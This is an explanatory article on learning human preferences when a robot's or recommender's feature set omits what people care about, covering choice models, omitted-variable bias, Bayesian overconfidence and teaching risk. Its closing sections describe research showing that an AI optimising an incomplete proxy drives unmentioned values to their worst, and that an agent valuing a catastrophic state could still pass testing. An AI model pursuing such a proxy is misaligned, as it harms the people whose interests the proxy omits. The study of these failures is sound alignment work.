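# Learning preferences that the designer's feature set cannot express

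## What is a feature set, and what does it leave out?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want from what they do. For example, a robot arm can learn from its owner's pushes, and a film service can learn from its viewers' clicks. The learner describes the world using a list of measurable properties, called features, such as the speed of a movement or the length of a film. People also care about properties that aren't on the list. When they give feedback about those properties, the learner can only treat it as evidence of their preferences about the listed features.

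Designing the feature set more carefully reduces the problem, but Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) expect some gap to remain whatever the designer does. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, they give the example of a household robot whose designer does not know how a future owner will want it to behave around the owner's possessions.

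### One task and three features

Many papers on robot teaching use some version of a scene in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop, while its owner sits nearby.

A *state* is everything the robot records about one moment. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a state is a list of nineteen numbers for the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, the table, the laptop and the person. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from the start of a movement to its end. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) represents each trajectory by 21 states.

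A *feature* is a number that the learner computes from a state, a trajectory or an item. The coffee robot's three features are efficiency, height above the table and distance to the laptop. The designer must decide how to measure each one. In the study by Bobu and colleagues, efficiency is the sum of the arm's squared speeds over the movement, so a high number means a wasteful path. Their laptop feature measures how far the cup intrudes into an imaginary sphere around the laptop. It is zero outside the sphere, so all paths that stay outside get the same value, even though the laptop's owner might want the coffee kept farther away.

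Write φ(s) for the feature values at a state s, and Φ(τ) for their totals along a trajectory τ. The *reward* is a single number for how good a trajectory is, and in the simplest and commonest case it is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + θ₃Φ₃(τ)

The *reward weights* θ set how much each feature counts, and in which direction. (Some papers use a cost to minimise instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.) The designer fixes the features and the learner estimates the weights. The *hypothesis space* is the set of reward functions that the learner can represent by varying θ. For the coffee robot, this space contains every trade-off between efficiency, height and the laptop, but no reward function that depends on anything else.

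Now suppose the owner mainly wants hot coffee kept away from their own body. No value of θ can express that preference, because distance to the body is a *missing feature*. The hypothesis space is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the owner's actual preferences. This can happen even when the robot senses where the person is. The nineteen numbers that Hwang and colleagues record include the person's position, but a robot with that record and only the three features above could not give that position any weight.

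### From behaviour to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then assumed that the reward is a linear combination of known features. They showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. This result depends heavily on the features being known.

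Many researchers prefer to estimate a reward rather than have the robot copy what it sees. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a survey of over a hundred papers, explains that copying reproduces the teacher's mistakes and transfers badly to new situations, while estimating a reward is an attempt to capture why the behaviour was desirable.

Demonstrations are the classic evidence of what people want, but people also give other kinds. Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original course once the person let go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as information about how the robot should do the task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, described all these signals as choices from a set of options, some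 of which the person is never shown. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends this description to ratings, and it also fits clicks.

| Feedback | What the person does | The options |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides the arm along a whole path | Every path the arm could take |
| Physical correction | Pushes the arm during its movement | Every push the person could have given |
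| Pairwise comparison | Watches two paths and picks one | The two paths |
| Rating | Scores one path | Every score on the scale |
| Click | Opens one film in a list | The films on the screen |

The hidden option sets are convenient because nobody has to show a person every path an arm could take. But Jeon and colleagues note that the learner may assume the wrong set and draw worse conclusions from the person's choice.

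People do not always choose the best option, so the learner needs a model of their errors. The usual one is the *noisily rational choice model*, also known as the Boltzmann model. It sets the probability of choosing option c from a set C at

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)), with the sum over all options c′ in C.

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better options, and β controls how strongly they favor them. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit they always pick the best option. Most work fixes β in advance, though some methods estimate it from the feedback. The model has long been used in psychology and economics. Jeon and colleagues also justify it by assuming only that a person comes, on average, within some margin of the best reward. The Boltzmann distribution is then the least committal distribution over the person's choices, and a wider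 margin corresponds to a lower β.

With two options the formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A over B) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

The two rewards affect the model's prediction only through their difference. For example, path A carries the coffee well clear of the laptop, with effort 4, height 2 and laptop distance 6, in invented units. Path B cuts across, with effort 2, height 2 and laptop distance 3. If the weights are −1 on effort, 0 on height and +1 on laptop distance, A earns 2 and B earns 1. The model then predicts that the person picks A with probability 0.73 if β = 1 and 0.95 if β = 3.

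The learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer the person's weights from their choices. Suppose the only rival hypothesis is that the person cares about effort alone, with weight −1. Under that hypothesis A earns −4 and B earns −2, so the probability of picking A is 0.12. The person picks A. If both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 86 per cent. A few more answers would almost settle the choice between these two hypotheses.

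Another path, C, matches A on effort, height and laptop distance but passes 20 centimetres from the owner's chest, while A stays 80 centimetres away. The owner would always pick A. The model assigns the two paths equal rewards, so it puts the probability of picking A at exactly one half for every θ and β, and the owner's answers never change the weights. Real paths seldom match on every known feature, and when they don't, the learner attributes the owner's choice to whichever known feature differs.

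Some criticism of the choice model is unrelated to missing features. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on models of human behaviour for robots, objects that the model comes from econometrics, where people choose among a few distinct options. A robot arm's possible paths form a continuum, and the standard formula counts nearly identical paths as separate alternatives. In the paper's user study, a variant that groups similar paths explained people's behaviour better. The standard form is still the default in most work on missing features.

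### Why designers keep the list short

If three features are too few, the designer could give the learner all nineteen numbers and let it learn what matters. In principle, it could then use anything the sensors record. But Bobu, Peng and colleagues report that systems that learn directly from raw observations can need thousands of demonstrations for each task before they perform well across varied conditions.

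In a simulation by Hwang and colleagues, each simulated person may seek, avoid or ignore each of five features, which makes 242 distinct preferences. The same three-way choice over nineteen raw numbers would make more than a billion. The task is even harder than that count suggests, because a distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates, so a learner that starts from coordinates has to learn how to compute distance as well as how much it matters.

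But people supply very little information. A comparison carries at most one bit, and Hwang and colleagues note that learning a single reward from comparisons often takes thousands of them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the weights. With five instances of each kind, demonstrations narrowed them most, because one demonstration rules out many alternatives while a comparison or a correction adds a single constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, but a coffee robot's owner will give only a limited amount. Demonstrations are also tiring, because the person has to keep the cup upright, avoid collisions and mind the laptop all at the same time.

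A short list of good features lets a system learn more from such scarce feedback. The survey by Bobu, Peng and colleagues describes an experiment in which people taught a robot its features one at a time. Rewards that used those features had about a third of the error of rewards that used raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the taught features were noisy. Features therefore help only if they are the right ones. Leaving a feature out reduces the feedback needed, but it also removes preferences that depend on that feature from the hypothesis space. Designers can now write features by hand, draw them from data or ask a language model to propose them, but the list still has to be short enough for people's feedback to determine the weights.

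### Five faults that look alike

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes three problems with feature sets. A set may lack a relevant feature, contain an irrelevant one, or describe something at the wrong level of abstraction. Research on robot teaching describes two more problems, in which the robot misbehaves even though the set contains the right feature.

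The problem here is a missing feature, and the running example is distance to the owner's body. Giving more feedback of the ordinary kind does not solve this problem, because the missing feature has no weight for the feedback to adjust.

An *underspecified* feature is in the set, but the feedback so far gives little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets it pass the laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from these demonstrations whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just focused on the cup, and it later carries the coffee uncomfortably close to the laptop. A question or another demonstration about the laptop would help, because the learner already has a weight for that feature and can adjust it.

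A feature may also work where the robot learned it and fail elsewhere. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine that a vase stood on the laptop during training, and that someone then moves the laptop but leaves the vase where it was. The training data don't determine whether the learned feature tracks the laptop or the vase. The robot has an unreliable laptop feature and needs more varied examples to improve it.

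Sometimes the feature is too narrow. An owner who steers coffee away from a laptop probably means to keep liquids away from anything that water would ruin. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, point out that a robot may learn "avoid laptops" from such demonstrations. It will then keep coffee away from laptops but not from phones. Strictly, the broader concept is also missing from the feature set, but widening the old feature is a simpler fix than adding a new one for each device.

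Designers can guard against omissions by listing everything in sight, but irrelevant features cause a different problem. The simulated coffee scene in *Asking Smarter Questions* includes an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen, none of which matters to the person. If the demonstrations happen to avoid the apple, a learner with an apple feature may give that feature weight.

Any of the five faults can lead the owner to push the arm to the left, and the learner receives the same push in every case. The coffee may have been coming too near the owner's chest, and the feature set has no feature for that. The owner may want the coffee kept away from the laptop but never managed to show that in their demonstrations. The laptop may have moved since training while the learned feature still tracks the vase, or the object on the right may be a phone. Or the arm may have been swerving right around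 an apple for no good reason, and the owner is undoing the swerve.

A robot that adds a feature whenever it cannot explain a person's push would sometimes be right. But Lourenço and colleagues warn that the feature set would grow without limit and fill with near-duplicates, and that the extra features would make more likely the spurious correlations that a short list was meant to prevent. The push may also have been clumsy, with nothing wrong with the feature set. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, identify a harder case, in which the person means something the robot cannot represent but the existing features still explain the push tolerably well. This will happen more often as the feature set gets richer. One push rarely reveals the mistake, and it may take many, in varied situations, before no single set of weights can explain them all.

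## What does a learner conclude when the feature that matters is missing?

A more flexible reward function would not help the coffee robot tell path A from path C, which differ only in how near the cup comes to its owner. Suppose the designer replaces the weighted sum with a neural network f that takes the three feature totals and returns a reward. Then R(A) and R(C) both equal f(4, 2, 6), whatever f is, so no number of comparisons, pushes or demonstrations can lead the robot to prefer A. If C takes even slightly less effort, the robot will always choose C.

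Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that describing every possible reward would take infinitely many features. Any finite set omits some of them, and applying a more powerful function to the remaining features does not recover what was omitted.

A network can separate a few more paths if it processes the features at each moment, before they are added up over the path. A path with heights 1 and 3 has the same total as a path with heights 2 and 2, but the squared heights add up to 10 for the first and 8 for the second. The network still cannot separate paths that match in every known feature at every moment. Such pairs are easy to find. For example, a path that passes the laptop on the left and its mirror image on the right can have identical speeds, heights and laptop distances throughout, even though only one passes close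 to the owner.

### The closest reward the learner can represent

When the paths also differ in some known feature, the learner has to set weights that account for the choices, usually by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. As feedback accumulates, these weights approach the true ones if the hypothesis space contains the person's preferences, and otherwise approach those of the closest model available.

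"Closest" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a person picks the first of two paths with probability p, and the model predicts q. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between them is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Lecture notes in Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the short argument that connects it to maximum likelihood. Over many choices, the average log-probability that the model assigns to them approaches p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). That expression equals p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which the weights cannot change, minus D. Making the choices as probable as possible therefore makes D as small as possible. For the full conditions, the notes refer to White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*.

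With many different pairs, the learner minimises the average of D over the pairs in its data, so a pair that comes up often counts for more. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how much this can matter in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. In the paper's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the model can represent only rewards of the form α, −α, 0, which amounts to a single feature with values 1, −1 and 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, α comes out at about 1 and the second answer, the person's favourite, ranks last. If nearly all are between the first and second, α comes out at about −0.5 and the favourite ranks first. The reversal happens even with unlimited data from a person who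 follows the choice model exactly.

A related problem arises when the learner has the right features but the wrong values for them, and more data does not fix this either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a bound on the error in the learned weights. One part of the bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the part due to the wrong feature values remains.

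Demonstrations lead to the same kind of compromise. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) starts from the average feature totals of the demonstrated paths. Many probability distributions over paths have those averages, and the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which favours particular paths as little as possible. The result is the noisily rational choice model. To find θ, the learner subtracts the averages its current weights produce from the demonstrated averages and moves the weights in the direction of the difference, repeating until the averages match. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the method this way.

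Matching averages is enough if the features are complete. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a person whose reward is θ* · Φ earns θ* times the average of Φ, so a robot with the same averages earns the same reward. Now add a missing feature M with weight ω. The robot falls short of the person by

ω × (average M in the demonstrations − average M on the robot's paths),

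and nothing in the fitting procedure controls that difference. If A and C were the only two paths and the owner demonstrated A every time, the fitted robot would still take each path half the time. The cup would pass 50 centimetres from the owner on average, instead of 80.

A learner with an incomplete feature set can still predict well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Its predicted routes shared 79 per cent of their distance with the routes drivers took, against 72 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The researchers assumed that drivers also weigh safety, stress and fuel, none of which was a feature. The learned penalty for a left turn may therefore reflect any mixture of these motives. This does not harm predictions as long as turns are related to the motives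 in the same way on new trips.

Some robots update their weights after every push, so they can learn something wrong from a single push. The standard rule changes the weights in proportion to how much the push changed the known features of the planned path. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a person who pushes the arm away from their body. This also brings the arm nearer to the table, so the robot learns to carry cups low. They call this *unintended learning*. When they asked 12 people to push a real arm, pushes meant to correct a feature the robot lacked still changed the weights on the features it had by amounts large enough to matter.

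### One known feature and one missing feature

A small example shows how large the error can be and what it depends on. The robot's only feature is distance to the laptop. Its owner compares pairs of paths, giving weight 1 to distance to the laptop and weight 2 to distance to their own body. The paths in each pair differ by +1 or −1 on each feature, and β is 1.

One path in each pair is farther from the laptop. If it is also farther from the owner, the features agree, and its reward is higher than the other path's by 1 + 2 = 3. If it is nearer to the owner, the features disagree, and its reward is lower by 2 − 1 = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the owner picks this path with probability σ(3) = 0.953 in the first case and σ(−1) = 0.269 in the second, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

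The robot cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. It records only how often the owner picks the path farther from the laptop. If the features agree in half the pairs, that happens with probability

0.5 σ(3) + 0.5 σ(−1) = 0.5 × 0.953 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.611.

The robot's model predicts σ(w) for a laptop weight w, so the best-fitting w is the number for which σ(w) = 0.611. This is the *logit* of 0.611, ln(0.611/0.389) = 0.45. The other cases need only different proportions:

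| Pairs in which the features agree | Probability of picking the path farther from the laptop | Learned laptop weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.953 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.611 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.884 | 2.03 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.953 + 0.9 × 0.269 = 0.337 | −0.68 |

The true laptop weight is 1 in every row. In the first row, though, w = 0.45 fits the owner's choices better than w = 1, with an average divergence of 0.28 instead of 0.32.

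The learned weights might reflect where the owner sits. If the owner is working at the laptop, a path that avoids the laptop usually avoids the owner too, and the robot learns that the owner cares about the laptop twice as much as they actually do. If the owner sits across the table, a path that gives the laptop more room usually comes closer to the owner. The owner often rejects such paths, so the robot learns a negative weight on distance from the laptop and will steer coffee towards it.

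In each room the learned weight predicts the frequency of the owner's choices exactly, so more comparisons from that room would give the designer no reason to doubt it. A robot trained with the owner beside the laptop expects them to pick the path farther from the laptop 88 per cent of the time. Once the owner moves across the table, they pick that path 34 per cent of the time. If equal numbers of comparisons from the two rooms are pooled, the features again agree 50 per cent of the time and the learned weight is 0.45, which is wrong for both rooms. If the features happened to agree about 68 per cent of the time, the robot would learn a weight of 1.

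In statistics, *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines misspecification by this dependence on the data. A fitted quantity is well specified only if its value does not depend on which inputs were sampled. The laptop weight does depend on them, so it is misspecified. The companion paper, *Models as Approximations I* (2014), notes that two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore get different values without either making a mistake. It adds that a wrong model looks better over a narrow range of inputs, which is a reason to be wary of a robot tested in only one kitchen.

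A reversed sign does not prove that a feature is missing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs preferences among four answers in which b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b. No reward function can fit this cycle, whatever features it uses. The best-fitting one gives one pair of answers a lower average reward than the other pair, even though direct comparisons between the pairs favor the first pair in average log-odds.

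### Omitted variables in economics

Economists call this problem *omitted-variable bias*. In ordinary linear regression, it arises only if the omitted variable is correlated with the included ones. Suppose the owner rated how much better one path was than the other on a numerical scale, and the robot fitted a straight line to the ratings. The learned laptop weight would be 1 + 2r, where r is the correlation between the two features. The weight would be correct, at 1, if the features were independent, but 2.6 if they agreed in 90 per cent of pairs and −0.6 if they agreed in 10 per cent.

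Choices behave differently. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, showed that in models of yes-or-no choices, leaving out a relevant variable pulls the other weights towards zero even if it is independent of them. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces the argument. A choice model has no natural unit for reward, so it measures every weight against the unexplained variation in people's choices, whose variance the Bradley–Terry model fixes at about 3.29. When a cause of the choices goes missing, its effect joins the unexplained part. The known weights then shrink by the factor

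1 / √(1 + b²v/3.29),

where b is the weight of the omitted variable and v its variance. With b = 2 and v = 1, the factor is 0.67.

The exact answer in the laptop example is 0.45, lower than the formula gives, because the formula accounts for the greater spread of the unexplained part but not for its changed shape. Cramer's simulations also produced factors below the predicted value. With samples of 3,000 choices and a predicted factor of 0.70, the factor was 0.66 when the omitted variable had a bell-shaped distribution and 0.61 when it took two values equally often.

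If the missing feature is independent of the others, its absence only slightly distorts what the robot learns about them. By the formula, all the known weights shrink by the same factor, so the trade-off between effort and laptop distance stays the same. Cramer also found that the average effect of a known variable on the probability of a choice hardly changed. In the laptop example, the effect of laptop distance with body distance held fixed is 0.22, and the model with weight 0.45 also gives 0.22. At 90 per cent agreement, the fitted model gives 0.77 for the same effect. Even when the average effect is correct, the robot doesn't take its distance from its owner's body into account.

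A learner can also mistake the shrinkage for carelessness. Bobu and colleagues (2020) note that multiplying θ by any positive number and dividing β by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A weight of 0.45 with β = 1 is therefore the same model as a weight of 1 with β = 0.45, which describes an owner with the right preference who makes more mistakes. Asking the same question twice can help distinguish a missing feature from carelessness. When the features are correlated, the missing feature looks less like noise and more like a different preference.

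A designer could try to choose comparisons in which nothing else varies systematically with the known features, as in a randomised experiment. This is hard with physical paths, because moving a cup away from one thing moves it towards another. It is even harder to check whether the known features vary with a feature that nobody has thought of.

### Certainty about a wrong answer

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every hypothesis instead of a single best estimate, but those probabilities don't show whether all the hypotheses fit the feedback badly. Bayes' rule divides each hypothesis's probability by the total over all of them, so if every hypothesis makes the feedback a thousand times less probable, the factor of a thousand cancels. Bobu and colleagues argued in both 2018 and 2020 that such learners infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

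In the example of the owner across the table, suppose the robot considers two laptop weights, +1 and −1, equally likely. Each time the owner picks the path farther from the laptop, the odds in favour of +1 are multiplied by σ(1)/σ(−1) = e, or about 2.7. Each time the owner picks the nearer path, the odds are divided by the same amount. In 100 comparisons, the owner will pick the farther path about 34 times and the nearer path about 66 times. The odds in favour of −1 are then e³², or about 80 trillion to one, although the owner's laptop weight is +1.

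Allowing every possible weight does not help. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's probability concentrates around the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, even when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. After 10,000 comparisons from across the table, the robot would put 95 per cent of its probability on weights between about −0.72 and −0.63. In such cases, an interval's actual chance of containing the right value can be arbitrarily far from the stated one (*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, 2020).

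Sometimes chance alone decides which weight the robot becomes sure of. If the features agree in about 34 per cent of pairs, the owner picks each kind of path half the time, so the weights +1 and −1 fit the choices equally badly. But in 100 comparisons, one kind of choice will typically outnumber the other by about ten by chance, which produces odds of around 22,000 to one for the weight it favours. A robot that could consider every weight would instead settle near zero and conclude that the owner was indifferent to the laptop.

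*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* describes a starker case involving a coin. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the other is that it favours tails, with every degree of bias equally likely. The coin then lands heads n times in a row. The evidence favours the fair coin by n + 1 to one, so after 99 heads a learner with only these two hypotheses is 99 per cent sure that the coin is fair. Anyone watching would suspect that the coin favours heads, but neither hypothesis allows for that.

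The same thing happens with more realistic models. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compares several theories of how neurons connect, using simulated wiring diagrams generated by one of the theories. When the researchers removed that theory from the list, the probability concentrated on one or two of the others. The theories that ended up with zero probability were almost all among those least like the true one, and the researchers suggest that ruling them out may still be informative. But ruling out options can also mislead, since the robot in the example of the owner across the table rules out the correct weight at 80 trillion to one.

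## What errors follow in inverse reinforcement learning?

A robot can be certain of the wrong reward weights and still behave acceptably if the paths it chooses happen to suit its owner. The owner's loss depends on how much of what they care about the feature set omits, and on how strongly the robot optimizes the features that are included.

### How much reward a missing feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on the gap, which they call the *teaching risk*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum θ* · φ(s) of features the teacher knows, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A turns the teacher's list of features into the learner's. It may drop some features or blend several into one. A change v in the true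 features is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The teaching risk is the most true reward that an invisible change of length 1 can carry:

ρ = max θ* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

It is 0 if the learner's features can express the true reward and 1 if they capture none of it.

If the owner gives weight 1 to distance from the laptop and weight 2 to distance from their own body, the weights scaled to unit length are 0.447 and 0.894. A robot that records only laptop distance cannot detect changes in body distance, so its teaching risk is 0.894. If the owner's weights were reversed, it would be 0.447. A robot that recorded only the sum of the two distances would also have just one feature, but its teaching risk would be 0.316.

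Suppose the learner imitates the teacher by matching the averages of the features it sees, as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning does. Haug and colleagues prove that its true reward then differs from the teacher's by less than

ε/σ + ρD.

Here ε is the upper limit on the remaining mismatch in the visible averages, σ converts that mismatch to the scale of the full features, and D is the greatest distance between the average features of any two ways of behaving. Better imitation reduces ε but does not change ρD. If A and C are the coffee robot's only paths, D is 60 centimetres and ρD is 0.894 × 60, or about 54. A robot that always took C would lose the full 54, and the maximum entropy robot, which takes each path half the time, would lose 27.

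A missing feature can also make the best behaviour a poor demonstration to learn from. In an example from the same paper, five cells stand in a row with rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle one. The best behaviour is to go right and shuttle between the last two cells. Going left and shuttling between the first two gives the same record of visits to the middle, so a learner that matches this record may end up in the two worst cells. A teacher who shuttles between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour earns less, but reduces the loss if the learner shuttles between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour instead.

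Haug and colleagues tested the bound on a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks, each with its own feature and a random weight. They gave learners between 1 and 100 random blends of these features and had them imitate an optimal teacher. As the teaching risk fell, the learners' results varied less. But many learners did well even at high risk, and the researchers call their bound overly conservative. High risk did the least harm when later rewards counted almost as much as early ones, because a learner then needed to know of only one good block, however far away.

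The bound is loose because it assumes that the worst invisible change can occur at full size. Some errors lie in directions that hardly matter. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes a program that infers another agent's reward from its behaviour. The researchers fixed three of the weights at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8. This made almost no difference, because they had picked the three features about which the behaviour carried the least information, and the method already suppressed such directions.

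Haug and colleagues also prove that, whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the best behaviour looks imperfect under every reward the learner can represent, so an ideal teacher would seem to make mistakes. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature averages has a smooth boundary. With finitely many states, that boundary has corners, and at a corner one behaviour can be optimal under both the true reward and a reward the learner can represent.

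The teacher can also use the teaching risk to choose which feature to add next, by picking the one that lowers the risk most. Over 100 simulated worlds with 70 candidate features each, this rule did much better than adding features at random and almost as well as simulating the learner's training with every candidate, which took far longer. But the teacher needs the true weights and the learner's feature set to compute the risk, so a designer who has never thought of a relevant feature, such as distance to the owner's body, cannot compute it.

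### A free parameter for every link in the road network

Researchers have enough driving demonstrations to measure how much a set of road features leaves out. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues learned rewards from 110 million trips over a graph of about 200 million road segments. The features of each link between segments include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

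The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these features and a neural network that combines them more flexibly. They then gave every link its own free parameter, which brought the worldwide model to 360 million parameters. This is equivalent to adding one feature per link, with the value 1 on that link and 0 everywhere else. A penalty on the size of the parameters keeps them near zero unless the trip data support larger values.

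The table gives the share of trips that the researchers' best method predicted exactly, from start to finish, in nine test cities.

| Reward | Driving | Mopeds and other two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Neural network plus link parameters | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The neural network gained less than one percentage point over the weighted sum. The link parameters then added four points for driving and nearly six for two-wheelers. We would expect this if, as Bobu and colleagues argue, a more powerful function cannot recover information that the features omit.

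The full model raised worldwide driving accuracy to 49.6 per cent, from 42.8 per cent with travel times plus hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The gain for two-wheelers, in the test cities only, was 24.1 per cent. Part of both gains comes from learning the weights instead of tuning them by hand, since even the weighted sum beat the hand-tuned costs.

In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The resulting penalty favoured a long, narrow detour. Drivers went through the gate anyway, so the model learned a large positive parameter for that road. In Spokane, the data marked a stretch of road with flexible posts across it as drivable, and the model learned a large negative parameter for it.

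These parameters do not carry over to other roads, because each belongs to a single link. This is partly why Barnes and colleagues rejected training in one region and deploying worldwide. A parameter moves away from zero only when drivers use its link more or less often than the model predicts. On a new road, or in a region with no recorded trips, it stays at zero and the model relies on the ordinary features alone. A parameter learned at the Nottingham gate therefore does not help the model with a similar gate in Leeds.

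The parameter also reflects that drivers use a road, but not why they use it. If someone began locking the gate, the model would keep recommending the route until data from new trips corrected it. One number per link also cannot express a preference that changes over time, and one of the paper's examples is a road in Syracuse that closes occasionally.

A coffee robot could copy the method by dividing the room into small cubes and learning a free weight for each. With enough demonstrations, it would learn to avoid the cubes around its owner's chair. If the owner then moved to another chair, the robot would still avoid the cubes around the empty one.

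### Pursuing an incomplete reward to the limit

A route planner can only choose among existing roads, which limits the damage a wrong weight can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system with more freedom. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective, called a *proxy*, that includes only J of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together, and lowering any one leaves room to raise another. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy can go no higher.

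If this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose one is still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little without reducing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the process had not converged.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible trajectory from an invented starting point.

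| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility rises only at first and then falls below its starting level, so a designer who tested the system only early on would see nothing wrong.

In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily low utility under two conditions. The first is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can change without limit unless the state becomes infeasible or its utility drops below that level. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Diminishing returns in every attribute are enough to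 meet the first condition, given some further assumptions about the form of the utility function and the constraint.

That proviso matters in the table, where utility stops falling at 14.1 because the constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. If the missing attribute's worst value is tolerable, the outcome is too. The model also assumes that the robot can always trade one attribute for another. That assumption fails when the owner sits beside the laptop and the robot cannot move the furniture, because keeping coffee away from the laptop then protects the owner too.

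Another objection is that the theorem covers only proxies that leave attributes out, whereas a proxy might include every attribute in simplified form. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) attribute this objection to Neth and find conditions under which some of these simplified proxies are also catastrophic.

In the simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and training guarantees that the agent's values match the human's in all but a given fraction of them. If people regard no state as perfect, one wrong state is enough to allow a catastrophe. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four settings. The agent values three of them exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The theorem shows that such an agent could pass the test, but not how likely training is to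 produce one.

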